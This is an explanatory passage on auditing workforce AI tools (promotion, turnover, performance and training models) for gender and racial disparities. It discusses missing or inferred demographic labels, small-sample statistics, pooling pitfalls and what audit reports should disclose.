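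In many organisations, women and minorities become scarcer towards the top, which is called vertical segregation. Fabris and colleagues warn that models reinforce it when developers treat past careers as the correct answer. In *There Are No Colorblind Models in a Colorful World*, Anderson, Bjarnadóttir and Ross show how this happens, using US federal personnel records that include gender, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. They selected about 5,800 people in the IT department of the Veterans Administration, roughly 75% of them men, and built a hypothetical tool that the department never used.

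The model predicted promotion, defined as a rise in pay grade with a raise of more than 10%. About 7% of the staff were promoted between early 2005 and early 2006. The model did not use gender. It gave higher scores to people who were younger, better educated and in lower grades, and the researchers used the scores to pick 10% of staff for management training. This selected men at a much higher rate than women, as the department had done in its past promotions.

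To check whether men had better qualifications, the researchers added gender to the model and found that men had 23% higher odds of promotion than women with similar records. This does not prove bias, because the records left out things such as annual reviews. The researchers could run this check only because the file included gender.

Their remedy, raising every woman's score to cancel the measured difference, is riskier than the diagnosis. After the change, the model chose 9.3% of women and 10.1% of men, a ratio of 0.92. A US employer that adjusted scores this way would risk a lawsuit, because Title VII bans adjusting test scores by sex. The adjustment is also slightly too large if Anderson and colleagues cut women's odds by 23% to match, because 23% higher odds for men means about 19% lower odds for women. The safer remedy is again to drop, for everyone, any input that favours men without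 predicting good management.

Accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. The gender-blind model was slightly more accurate for women than for men, probably because so few women had been promoted that predicting "no" was usually correct. In a sample dashboard in the same paper, a model is 100% accurate for non-binary employees because the employer had never selected any for the programme.

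Predicting who will succeed as a manager, instead of who will be promoted, would not solve this. An employer can see how well people manage only after making them managers, so the training data include only people whom earlier decision makers favoured.

Turnover models have a different weakness in their target. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) uses professional profiles and companies' financial statements because firms keep their internal performance records private. It counts a departure whenever someone moves to another company within the six-month prediction period, but a profile doesn't show whether the person resigned or was dismissed. If a company has pushed out older women, for example, the model may learn that older women tend to leave. Employers can then reuse such forecasts to choose whom to dismiss. Fabris and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of 300 HR leaders at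 US companies said software would help them decide on layoffs that year.

### Performance ratings as the target

A performance model usually learns to predict the rating a line manager would give. The table covers 100 men and 100 women and shows how such a model can treat both sexes equally by one measure and still pass on the managers' bias.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who perform at a high level | 40 | 40 |
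| Employees whom managers rate high | 40 | 30 |
| Employees whom the model rates high | 40 | 30 |
| Employees for whom the model matches the manager | 90 | 90 |

The model's predictions match managers' judgements for about 90% of men and 90% of women, so it passes a comparison of accuracy between the groups. Its impact ratio is 0.75 because it has learned to underrate women as the managers do. In a real audit, the first row would be missing, so the auditor would see a gap between the groups but not know how much of it came from the managers' judgement.

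The bias can also spread to other tools. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes studies that used appraisals to identify employees with high potential and to model their progress within a company. Ratings affect a promotion tool built this way both directly, as an input, and indirectly, through the past promotions that good ratings produced.

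Auditors can check the ratings themselves by comparing them with results that depend less on a manager's opinion, such as sales or error counts. The comparison works only among people with similar assignments, because managers, and increasingly software, decide who gets the best clients. Auditors can also follow people who change managers. If women's ratings rise when they leave certain managers and men's do not, the old ratings are suspect.

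The wording of an appraisal form can also disadvantage women. Fabris and colleagues report that women are often penalised for appearing self-confident, because others then see them as less warm. A form that scores both leadership and warmth can therefore mark a woman down for behaviour that earns a man points. The auditor should compare men's and women's scores on each question, since a gap on one vague question is easier to investigate and fix than a gap in the overall rating.

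### Access to training, completion and benefit

Disparities in employee training can arise at several stages, but a selection rate measures only the first. For example, an employer might use a tool to recommend staff for a course, then follow up two years later.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 100 | 100 | – |
| Offered a place | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
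| Completed the course | 40 | 24 | 0.75 |
| Moved to a better job | 20 | 12 | 1.00 |

The offers just pass the four-fifths rule. But the ratios at each stage multiply, so eligible women complete the course and move to a better job at 0.60 times the rate of eligible men (0.80 for offers × 0.75 for completion × 1.00 for job moves). The completion gap may have nothing to do with the tool. Evening classes, for instance, are harder to attend for people with young children. An employer could fix that by changing the timetable, but not by retraining the model.

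The last row is weak evidence of who benefits from the course, because some people would have moved up without it. Half of the men and half of the women who graduated from the course moved to better jobs. Suppose that 40% of similar men and 20% of similar women who did not take it also did. The course then added 10 percentage points for men and 30 for women, so a tool that offered women fewer places would be withholding the course from the group it helps more. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the people who took the course resemble those who did not, so assigning scarce places by lottery would give much better evidence.

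Qin and colleagues describe training recommenders that learn from employees' course records, including one at a Chinese technology company and another at a multinational IT firm. If managers used to send mostly men on leadership courses, such a tool can learn to recommend those courses to people with typically male careers. The auditor should also find out what each course is for. A place on a leadership programme is a benefit, but one on a course for poor performers may be a warning, in which case a high selection rate is a disadvantage for the group.

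### Workforce models that nobody tested by gender or race

It is often impossible to tell from published research how these systems treat women or minorities. In their survey, Qin and colleagues give legal restrictions as the main reason employee and training records stay closed. The records contain private information about staff and can also reveal a company's training strategy. They add that many studies of employee data do not discuss gender or racial diversity, which prevents others from checking career forecasts, ratings and training outcomes for bias. Legal restrictions do not fully explain this omission, because the survey also lists gender among the details that employee profiles typically contain. Some researchers may have had gender data but not compared results for men and women.

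Other datasets contain no such field. Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *JobHop v2*, converted résumés from the Flemish public employment service, VDAB, into 355,315 career histories with about two million jobs. VDAB had masked personal details and rare terms before sharing the résumés. The published records contain occupations, dates and education levels, but not gender or race, and without names, auditors cannot estimate either. The researchers warn that models trained on the data may perpetuate past inequities, and call for rigorous testing across demographic groups before anyone uses such models.

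The same team then built such a model, *STEP* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026), which predicts a person's next job from their earlier jobs, the time between them and, where available, their education. It outperformed earlier methods on four career datasets. It was trained to make correct predictions, with no fairness objective, and the researchers again recommend testing by group before use. One of the datasets, *KARRIEREWEGE* (2024), covers 568,888 careers from the German Federal Employment Agency. Its paper also warns of discriminatory predictions if some groups are overrepresented.

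These warnings are honest, but they leave fairness testing to an employer or agency that may not know how to do it. The results support a claim about accuracy but not about fairness. VDAB is better placed than the researchers to test fairness, because a public employment service normally registers jobseekers' sex. It could probably run the model on its own records and publish only the totals for men and women.

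### Studies that inferred gender and race

Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, estimated missing gender and race data from names. They studied the first five years of 228,710 US graduates' careers, using online profiles collected by the data company Lightcast. Lightcast sent them a list of names without the career data. They added gender and race estimates to the list and returned it, and Lightcast then added the estimates to the profiles and removed the names. In tests, the estimates were 93.4% accurate for gender and 84% accurate for race.

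About 54% of the graduates had moved to a better-paid occupation by the fifth year. Women had 14% lower odds of doing so than men with similar recorded characteristics. If 54% of those men moved up, about 50% of the women did. Black graduates had 7% lower odds than white graduates, and Asian graduates had 14% higher odds. Women also gained less than men from each kind of job change that the study compared, including a new occupation at the same employer. According to the abstract, the same was true of Black graduates, but the regressions showed no significant difference between Black and white graduates' gains from a job change.

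Achananuparp and colleagues describe the race results as conservative because labelling errors generally shrink estimated effects. Random errors do, but Xin and colleagues found that errors related to the outcome do not always have this effect. A name-based method avoids the errors that come from addresses, but names can also signal class or immigrant background, which affect careers.

The outcome measure is less reliable than the gender labels. The researchers used a language model to assign each job to an occupation, and human raters judged about 72% of its answers correct. They then gave everyone in an occupation the average wage for their state and year, so a promotion within the same occupation would not count as advancement for women or men. The study is good evidence of a gender difference in early careers across the country, but an employer cannot use it to determine whether its own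 promotion tool is fair.

### Public surveys that record gender and race

Some long-running US surveys record people's jobs along with their gender and race. Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024), in *LABOR-LLM*, used three of them: the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and two cohorts of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY). They wrote each person's history as a short résumé and fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, to predict the next occupation from a list of 335. Gender was the most important demographic detail for these predictions.

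A career tool that uses gender in this way will tend to steer women towards jobs that women have held before. An auditor could use the surveys to measure how strongly it does so, but the published comparison groups people by education rather than gender.

The study also shows how poorly a model can transfer from one population to another. It measures error by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely occupations the model is choosing among. The smaller version of the model, trained on the PSID, scored 8.2 on the PSID but 10.7 and 10.5 on the two NLSY cohorts. Models trained on those cohorts scored 8.3 and 6.4. These surveys all describe US workers, and a single employer's staff could differ from any of them much more than they differ from each other. An auditor can use a survey to check whether a type of model tends to disadvantage women, but still has to test the employer's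 version on the employer's staff.

Surveys can also help separate a gap that career histories account for from one that they do not. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, trained a model of careers on 24 million online résumés, then adapted it to the PSID, which records gender and wages. They split the wage gap as follows:

$$\text{raw gap} = \underbrace{E_W[\mu_W(X) - \mu_M(X)]}_{\text{unexplained}} + \underbrace{E_W[\mu_M(X)] - E_M[\mu_M(X)]}_{\text{explained}}$$

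Here $\mu_W(X)$ and $\mu_M(X)$ are the expected wages of women and men with career history $X$, while $E_W$ and $E_M$ are averages over women's and men's histories. The study uses the logarithm of wages, but dollars make a simpler example. Suppose men with unbroken careers earn $30 an hour and women $28, while men with career breaks earn $20 and women $19. If 80% of men and 50% of women have unbroken careers, men average $28.00 and women $23.50. Averaged over women's histories, women earn $1.50 less than men with the same history, which is the unexplained part of the $4.50 gap. The other $3.00 comes from women's more frequent career breaks.

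A model that ignored career breaks would leave the whole $4.50 unexplained. Vafa and colleagues show that this can happen even with a model that predicts wages well, because training for accuracy can discard details that matter little for prediction but differ between men and women. Their method adjusts the training to keep such details, and with it, career history explained more of the gender wage gap than standard economic models had found.

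The explained part is not necessarily fair, because career histories include the promotions and assignments that people did or did not get. Disparate impact law also examines neutral criteria such as a penalty for career breaks. An auditor can use the split to decide where to look, but the employer still has to show that the criterion predicts good work.

### Public and artificial HR datasets

Developers who cannot get real personnel files often use free datasets from the internet. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, ran eight tools that build models automatically on HR datasets of this kind. One covers more than 54,000 employees, 8.5% of whom were promoted. Another, IBM's HR Analytics file, covers 1,470 employees, about 16% of whom left. Each dataset had to be free, in table form and include demographic information, so the study did not have to deal with missing gender data.

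Narayanan found that most of the tools gave users little help in detecting bias, and very few displayed results by group. This kind of data can support that conclusion about the software, but it is much weaker evidence about employees. IBM's data scientists invented the HR Analytics records, so a gender gap in them reflects only how IBM generated the file. On the promotion file, a model that promotes nobody is 91.5% accurate and has no gender gap.

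### Testing a small promotion round

Even with complete records, one round of promotions may be too small to test. In the grade described earlier, the employer promoted 20 of 100 men and 6 of 50 women. The impact ratio is 0.60, far below the four-fifths threshold. Under equal chances, the pooled rate would be 26 / 150 = 0.173, and the test statistic is

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.12}{\sqrt{0.173 \times 0.827 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{50}\right)}} \approx 1.22$$

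Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time, or 26% by Fisher's exact test. If three of the places had gone to women instead of men, the women's rate would have been slightly higher than the men's. Bommasani and colleagues flagged adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the test statistic above 1.96, so they would not have flagged this round. That does not show that the round was fair, because the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.26 to 1.40, which includes both a severe disadvantage for women and a clear advantage.

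Adding more years helps. The table assumes the same numbers recur each year. The last column shows the average effect if the auditor infers gender and mislabels a random 10% of each sex.

| Years | Men promoted | Women promoted | 95% interval for the ratio | Test statistic, correct gender | Test statistic, mislabelled gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 100 | 6 of 50 | 0.26 to 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
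| 2 | 40 of 200 | 12 of 100 | 0.33 to 1.09 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 60 of 300 | 18 of 150 | 0.37 to 0.98 | 2.11 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 100 of 500 | 30 of 250 | 0.41 to 0.88 | 2.73 | 2.14 |

With correct records, the gap becomes significant after three years. With mislabelled gender, it takes five, and the measured ratio is about 0.69 instead of 0.60. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the ratio, but the correction does not restore the lost evidence. For a workforce of this size, asking 150 people or checking the payroll file is far better than guessing gender from names.

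Combining promotion data from several years can create a false disparity. Suppose an employer promotes 30% of 100 men and 30% of 20 women in a good year, then 10% of 100 men and 10% of 100 women in a bad one. The totals are 40 of 200 men and 16 of 120 women, a ratio of 0.67, although the rates were equal in both years. The auditor should calculate how many women would have been promoted each year at equal rates, here 6 and 10, and compare the sum with the actual number. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this and allows for chance. It can also combine data from departments with different promotion rates.

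If a manager gives the same woman a low annual rating three years in a row, that is closer to one piece of evidence than three, so the auditor should group the ratings by person, and ideally by manager too.

Pooling also works only if the tool stayed the same. If the vendor has changed it, the auditor can run the current version on old candidate lists. The result will look too good if the vendor trained the new version on the promotions made from those lists.

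### The absence of promotion audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers promotion as well as hiring, but Gerchick and colleagues found no audit specifically of a promotion tool among the 116 they collected. Some of the audited tools may also rank internal candidates. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and the law lets auditors pool data from different positions and employers, so readers often cannot tell whose decisions the figures cover.

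Employers in the city may still have such tools despite the absence. Managers usually make the final decision on promotions, which makes it easier for an employer to decide that its software falls outside the law. Another likely reason is the small number of promotions at each employer. Pooling several employers' promotions would produce a larger sample, but each employer has its own grades, eligibility rules and managers. A pooled average impact ratio of 0.95 could hide one company's ratio of 0.60, and a company could publish an audit that contains none of its own promotions.

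### Why colleagues are easier to identify than applicants

Colleagues can identify people in an anonymous employee file more easily than a stranger can identify people in an anonymous applicant file, because they know when people joined, which teams they worked in and who was on leave. If only one person moved from finance to engineering in 2024, a colleague who sees that move in the file can identify them and learn their rating, their promotion forecast and perhaps their ethnicity.

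Johary and colleagues removed locations from the Flemish records and gave dates only to the nearest quarter. Those steps protect people much better among 355,315 careers than they would in a grade of 150 employees, where a start date and two job titles may identify someone. Achananuparp and colleagues arranged an exchange of names with Lightcast. An employer could copy it to keep names away from the analysts, but an analyst who works there might still recognise people from their careers.

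Methods designed for millions of people do not work well on small groups either. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and Badrinarayanan, 2026) describes the LinkedIn system discussed earlier, which adds random noise to its results. Noise that shifts a count by three would be negligible among LinkedIn's US members. In the promotion round above, it could change the number of women promoted from 6 to 3 or 9, and the impact ratio to 0.30 or 0.90.

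Employers should give an outside auditor counts instead of career histories when counts are enough, and keep results for very small groups confidential. Employers usually announce promotions, which makes other details about the people promoted easier to work out. If a table shows that a team's only promoted employee identified as Hispanic, anyone who sees it and has read the announcement can tell how that person answered the survey.

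## Reporting what the audit can and cannot show

An audit report can mislead people even when every calculation is correct. An impact ratio of 0.98 is close to parity, but it means little if it leaves out hundreds of assessed people whose gender is unknown, or if it combines twenty different jobs. Regulators and rejected applicants usually see only the report, so it has to contain what they need to judge the figures.

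### What an audit report should contain

| Item | What the auditor should state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and decision | The tool's version, the job, the dates and what counted as selection | A new version or cutoff can change the ratio |
| People assessed | How many there were, how they entered the pool, and whether the data come from real use | A ratio for nominees or invented applicants may not describe everyone affected |
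| Unknown group | How many people have no recorded gender or race, why, and how many of them the tool selected | Readers can see whether these people fared differently from the rest |
| Source of group labels | Self-identification, HR records or inference, and whether the employer asked before or after the decision | Rejected people answer less often if the employer asks afterwards |
| Label errors | For inferred labels, the share of each group labelled correctly, separately for selected and rejected people | Errors related to the decision can hide or exaggerate a disparity |
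| Results | Counts, selection rates, ratios and 95% intervals, including for race and sex combined | Readers can repeat the calculation |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest ratios that the missing answers allow, next to the ratio for known people | The single figure looks more certain than it is |
| Other assumptions | The ratio under other reasonable pools, cutoffs and corrections | Readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one choice |
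| Groups not assessed | The groups that were too small to test | Readers may otherwise assume that these groups passed |

The definition of selection needs particular care. Bommasani and colleagues counted an applicant as recommended if pymetrics' model gave a score above 0.5, the same threshold the company uses in its published results. But some clients saw three tiers, from "do not recommend" to "highly recommend", and others saw five. An employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a very different impact ratio from the published one.

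The auditor should choose the alternative assumptions before seeing the results and report the results for all of them. If an auditor tries six and publishes only the most favourable result, readers cannot know about the other five.

Even large datasets contain groups too small to assess. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) used US census data and left out any group with fewer than 25 people in a test sample. On average, about six of the 18 possible combinations of race and sex fell below that limit. An employer's applicant pool will usually be smaller, so an auditor should expect to write "not assessed" often.

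### How often missing labels changed the choice of model

Employers may also use an audit to choose among several models. Tomar tested whether missing demographic data would change that choice. The study trained models on the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey. The models predicted income, employment, public health insurance coverage and whether someone had moved, none of which is an employer's decision.

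For each task, Tomar trained an ordinary model and four versions meant to be fairer, then picked a winner under each of four rules. One rule favours the model with the highest accuracy for the group on which it is least accurate. Tomar then hid race and sex labels in ten ways and picked the winners again. In seven of these scenarios, Tomar hid labels at random, leaving between 0% and 80% of them. In the other three, members of the largest race-and-sex group were four times as likely as everyone else to keep their labels.

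Hiding labels changed the winner in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. But when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, the winner changed 53.8% of the time.

| Labels available | Comparisons in which the winner changed |
|---|---|
| 80%, hidden at random | 20.1% |
| 50%, hidden at random | 29.5% |
| 10%, hidden at random | 42.2% |
| 10%, hidden unevenly | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% |
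| All, but a different random seed | 53.8% |

The figure for no labels is inflated. Without labels, two of the fairer versions become identical to the ordinary model, and the study broke ties alphabetically, so some of the changes it counted were between identical models with different names. Counting identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar's results don't show that missing data hardly matter. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that train and adjust the models, and judged the winners using everyone's recorded race and sex, which an auditor with incomplete records can't do. The reruns also drew different samples of people, and Tomar acknowledges that rerunning on the same sample would probably change the winner less often.

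The "fairest" model often won by very little. When Tomar counted only changes in which both winners had led by at least one percentage point, hiding labels changed the winner 18.1% of the time. An employer that claims to have chosen the least discriminatory model should therefore report how far that model led the others and whether it wins again on a rerun.

The employer should also report accuracy, because a narrower gap in error rates can look like an improvement even when accuracy has fallen. One method in the study sets a different cutoff for each group, which Title VII forbids for employment tests. It narrowed the gap in error rates between combined race-and-sex groups by 8.7 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served group.

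Tomar proposes nine disclosures, three of which were missing from every standard the study considered: which candidate models make identical predictions, how often the result changes on a rerun with complete labels, and which combined group fares worst and how stable that finding is. They take little extra work, because an auditor comparing models already has most of the figures. But Tomar has not tested whether regulators or buyers judge reports better with them, and several are irrelevant when the audit covers only one tool.

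### Why each job needs its own result

Combining jobs can reverse the direction of a disparity. Suppose one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 140 of 400 (35%) | 195 of 400 (49%) | 1.39 |

The tool selects members of B at three-quarters of A's rate in each job. B has the higher overall rate only because most of its members applied for job 1, where the tool selects most applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An auditor who published only the last row would report adverse impact against A, the wrong group, because A's overall rate is 0.72 times B's and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

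Separate results make gaps harder to detect, because each job has fewer applicants. In job 2, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 27% of the time. The auditor can combine the evidence without pooling applicants across jobs by using the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, as for promotions over several years. If the two groups had equal selection rates within each job, the tool would have selected about 214 members of B (195 for job 1 and 19 for job 2). It selected 195 in total, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times.

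### Disparities hidden in pymetrics' totals

The Stanford-led study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues shows how much an overall figure can hide. They analysed recommendations for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. For race, they used only applicants' own answers and did not fill in missing ones. Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, but the results were different when they tested each position separately.

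| Group | Positions tested | Ratio below 0.8 and statistically significant | Still significant after correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The correction is needed because some of the hundreds of positions would fail by chance alone. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The uncorrected counts are still worth publishing, because a regulator might investigate a single position.

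In the corrected results, about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. If the tool had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group in each position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Gender disparities were much rarer, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

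An audit that grouped similar jobs would have missed most of these disparities. When the researchers combined positions by occupation, the ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, so the researchers think they have underestimated the total adverse impact. That is probably right for the number of people affected, because the figures leave out everyone whose race is unknown. It is less certain for the number of positions with adverse impact, since the missing answers could move a position's ratio either way. The other 974 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, so it would be wrong to say they passed.

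The researchers recommend that auditors measure adverse impact by position, and warn that New York City's official example appears to merge data from several employers. An auditor in the city can publish the required table and add a separate table for each position.

### Wording the conclusion

Small changes in wording can change a finding. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for the public, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the AI "discriminated" against their group. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. "Discriminated" also goes further than the paper, in which Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that adverse impact does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. An auditor should state what each percentage is a percentage of and report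 the ratio without a legal verdict.

The EEOC has voted to withdraw the selection Guidelines that contained the four-fifths rule. According to the EEOC's summary of the plan, quoted by the National Law Review, the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The phrase "complies with the four-fifths rule" is therefore ambiguous as well as legally weak, so it is better to call 0.8 a benchmark.

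The three cases below show how the conclusion depends on the evidence. In each, the tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and half of the people whose gender is unknown. The last column extends the range at both ends by the 95% margin for chance.

| Women selected | People of unknown gender | Ratio among known people | Range allowed by the unknown group | Range allowing for chance as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
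| 320 of 1,000 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.78 |
| 490 of 1,000 | 60 | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.04 | 0.85 to 1.13 |
| 490 of 1,000 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.61 to 1.58 | 0.56 to 1.71 |

In the first case, the auditor can report a disparity:

> From January to June, the screener advanced 320 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men who applied for the customer service job, so women's selection rate was 0.64 times men's. The gender of 60 other applicants is unknown. The ratio is below 0.8 whatever their gender, even allowing for chance. The audit did not examine whether the screener predicts job performance.

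This conclusion requires the ratio to stay below the benchmark even under the assumptions most favourable to the tool. The last sentence matters because the employer may still be able to justify the practice.

To exclude a disparity, the auditor has to make the least favourable assumptions instead. No audit can rule out every difference, so the conclusion has to name the size it rules out:

> The screener advanced 490 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.98. Allowing for chance and for 60 applicants of unknown gender, the ratio is between 0.85 and 1.13. These data rule out a ratio below 0.8 for either sex in this job and period, but not a smaller disparity.

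A result that is not statistically significant is not enough to support this conclusion. The promotion round described earlier had a ratio of 0.60, but the gap was not significant because so few people were in the round.

In the third case, the ratio among known people is still 0.98, but the auditor cannot reach the same conclusion:

Among applicants of known gender, the screener advanced 490 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. The gender of 600 others is unknown. Depending on their gender, the ratio of women's advancement rate to men's could be from 0.56 to 1.71. These data do not show whether the screener disadvantages women, men or neither. A survey of a random sample of the 600 could narrow this range.

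As with the earlier bounds, the auditor can also state what would have to be true for the tool to fail. If 300 of the 600 are women, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if the screener advanced at most 83 of them and at least 217 of the 300 men. Many readers will find that implausible, and the auditor may say so, as long as they keep that judgement separate from what the data establish.

All three conclusions assume that the recorded genders are correct. If the auditor inferred them, the ranges must also allow for labelling errors.

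Readers can check a report by calculating the lower bound with the shortcut given earlier. In the third case, it is 0.98 × 1,000 / 1,600 = 0.61. If the lower bound is below 0.8 and the auditor still declares a pass, the auditor has relied on an assumption about the people whose data are missing and should state that assumption in the report.

### The pressure to declare a pass

A client that pays for an audit usually wants a clean result, and a finding that the data are inconclusive is hard to advertise. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, written around 2021, compares these audits with financial ones. Investors lose money when a financial auditor misses fraud, so the auditor's reputation suffers. Professional standards also limit how financial auditors work, and courts can hold them liable for negligence. Auditors of hiring algorithms had none of these pressures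 to be rigorous. If an auditor cleared a tool and its owner then lost a discrimination case, the auditor would share the liability only if the contract provided for it.

Even New York's law sets no pass mark, so auditors still risk little by being too lenient and may lose clients by being strict.

Clients can also exaggerate what a careful report shows. HireVue's audit examined only the documentation for one assessment. Brookings describes how the company misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

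Auditors can protect themselves by agreeing on the benchmark, the assumptions and all three possible conclusions before anyone sees the results. The contract can also require the client to publish the conclusion in full whenever it mentions the audit, and let the auditor correct a misleading summary. Financial auditors may decline to give an opinion when they lack evidence, and auditors of hiring tools should treat "cannot decide" as an equally normal result.

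### The legal risk of a written finding

A written finding of disparity can help a rejected applicant's lawyer, and an employer that acts on the finding now has less legal protection. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines encouraged employers to conduct a "reasonable self-analysis" and allowed them to take reasonable voluntary action if they found adverse impact. The EEOC has now withdrawn those guidelines. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to review any programme that gives an advantage based on a protected characteristic.

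Rejected women could therefore cite the ratio of 0.64 in the first case against the employer, and men could cite a recommendation to "advance more women" as evidence that sex motivated later decisions. The auditor should report the disparity in one document and put proposed changes in a separate one, written with the employer's lawyers.

Lawyers may reasonably ask an auditor to remove words such as "illegal" or "biased" that the audit cannot support. They should not ask the auditor to call the results "inconclusive" when the figures show a disparity. If a plaintiff's expert then recalculated the ratio, the employer would have to explain both the disparity and the misleading report.
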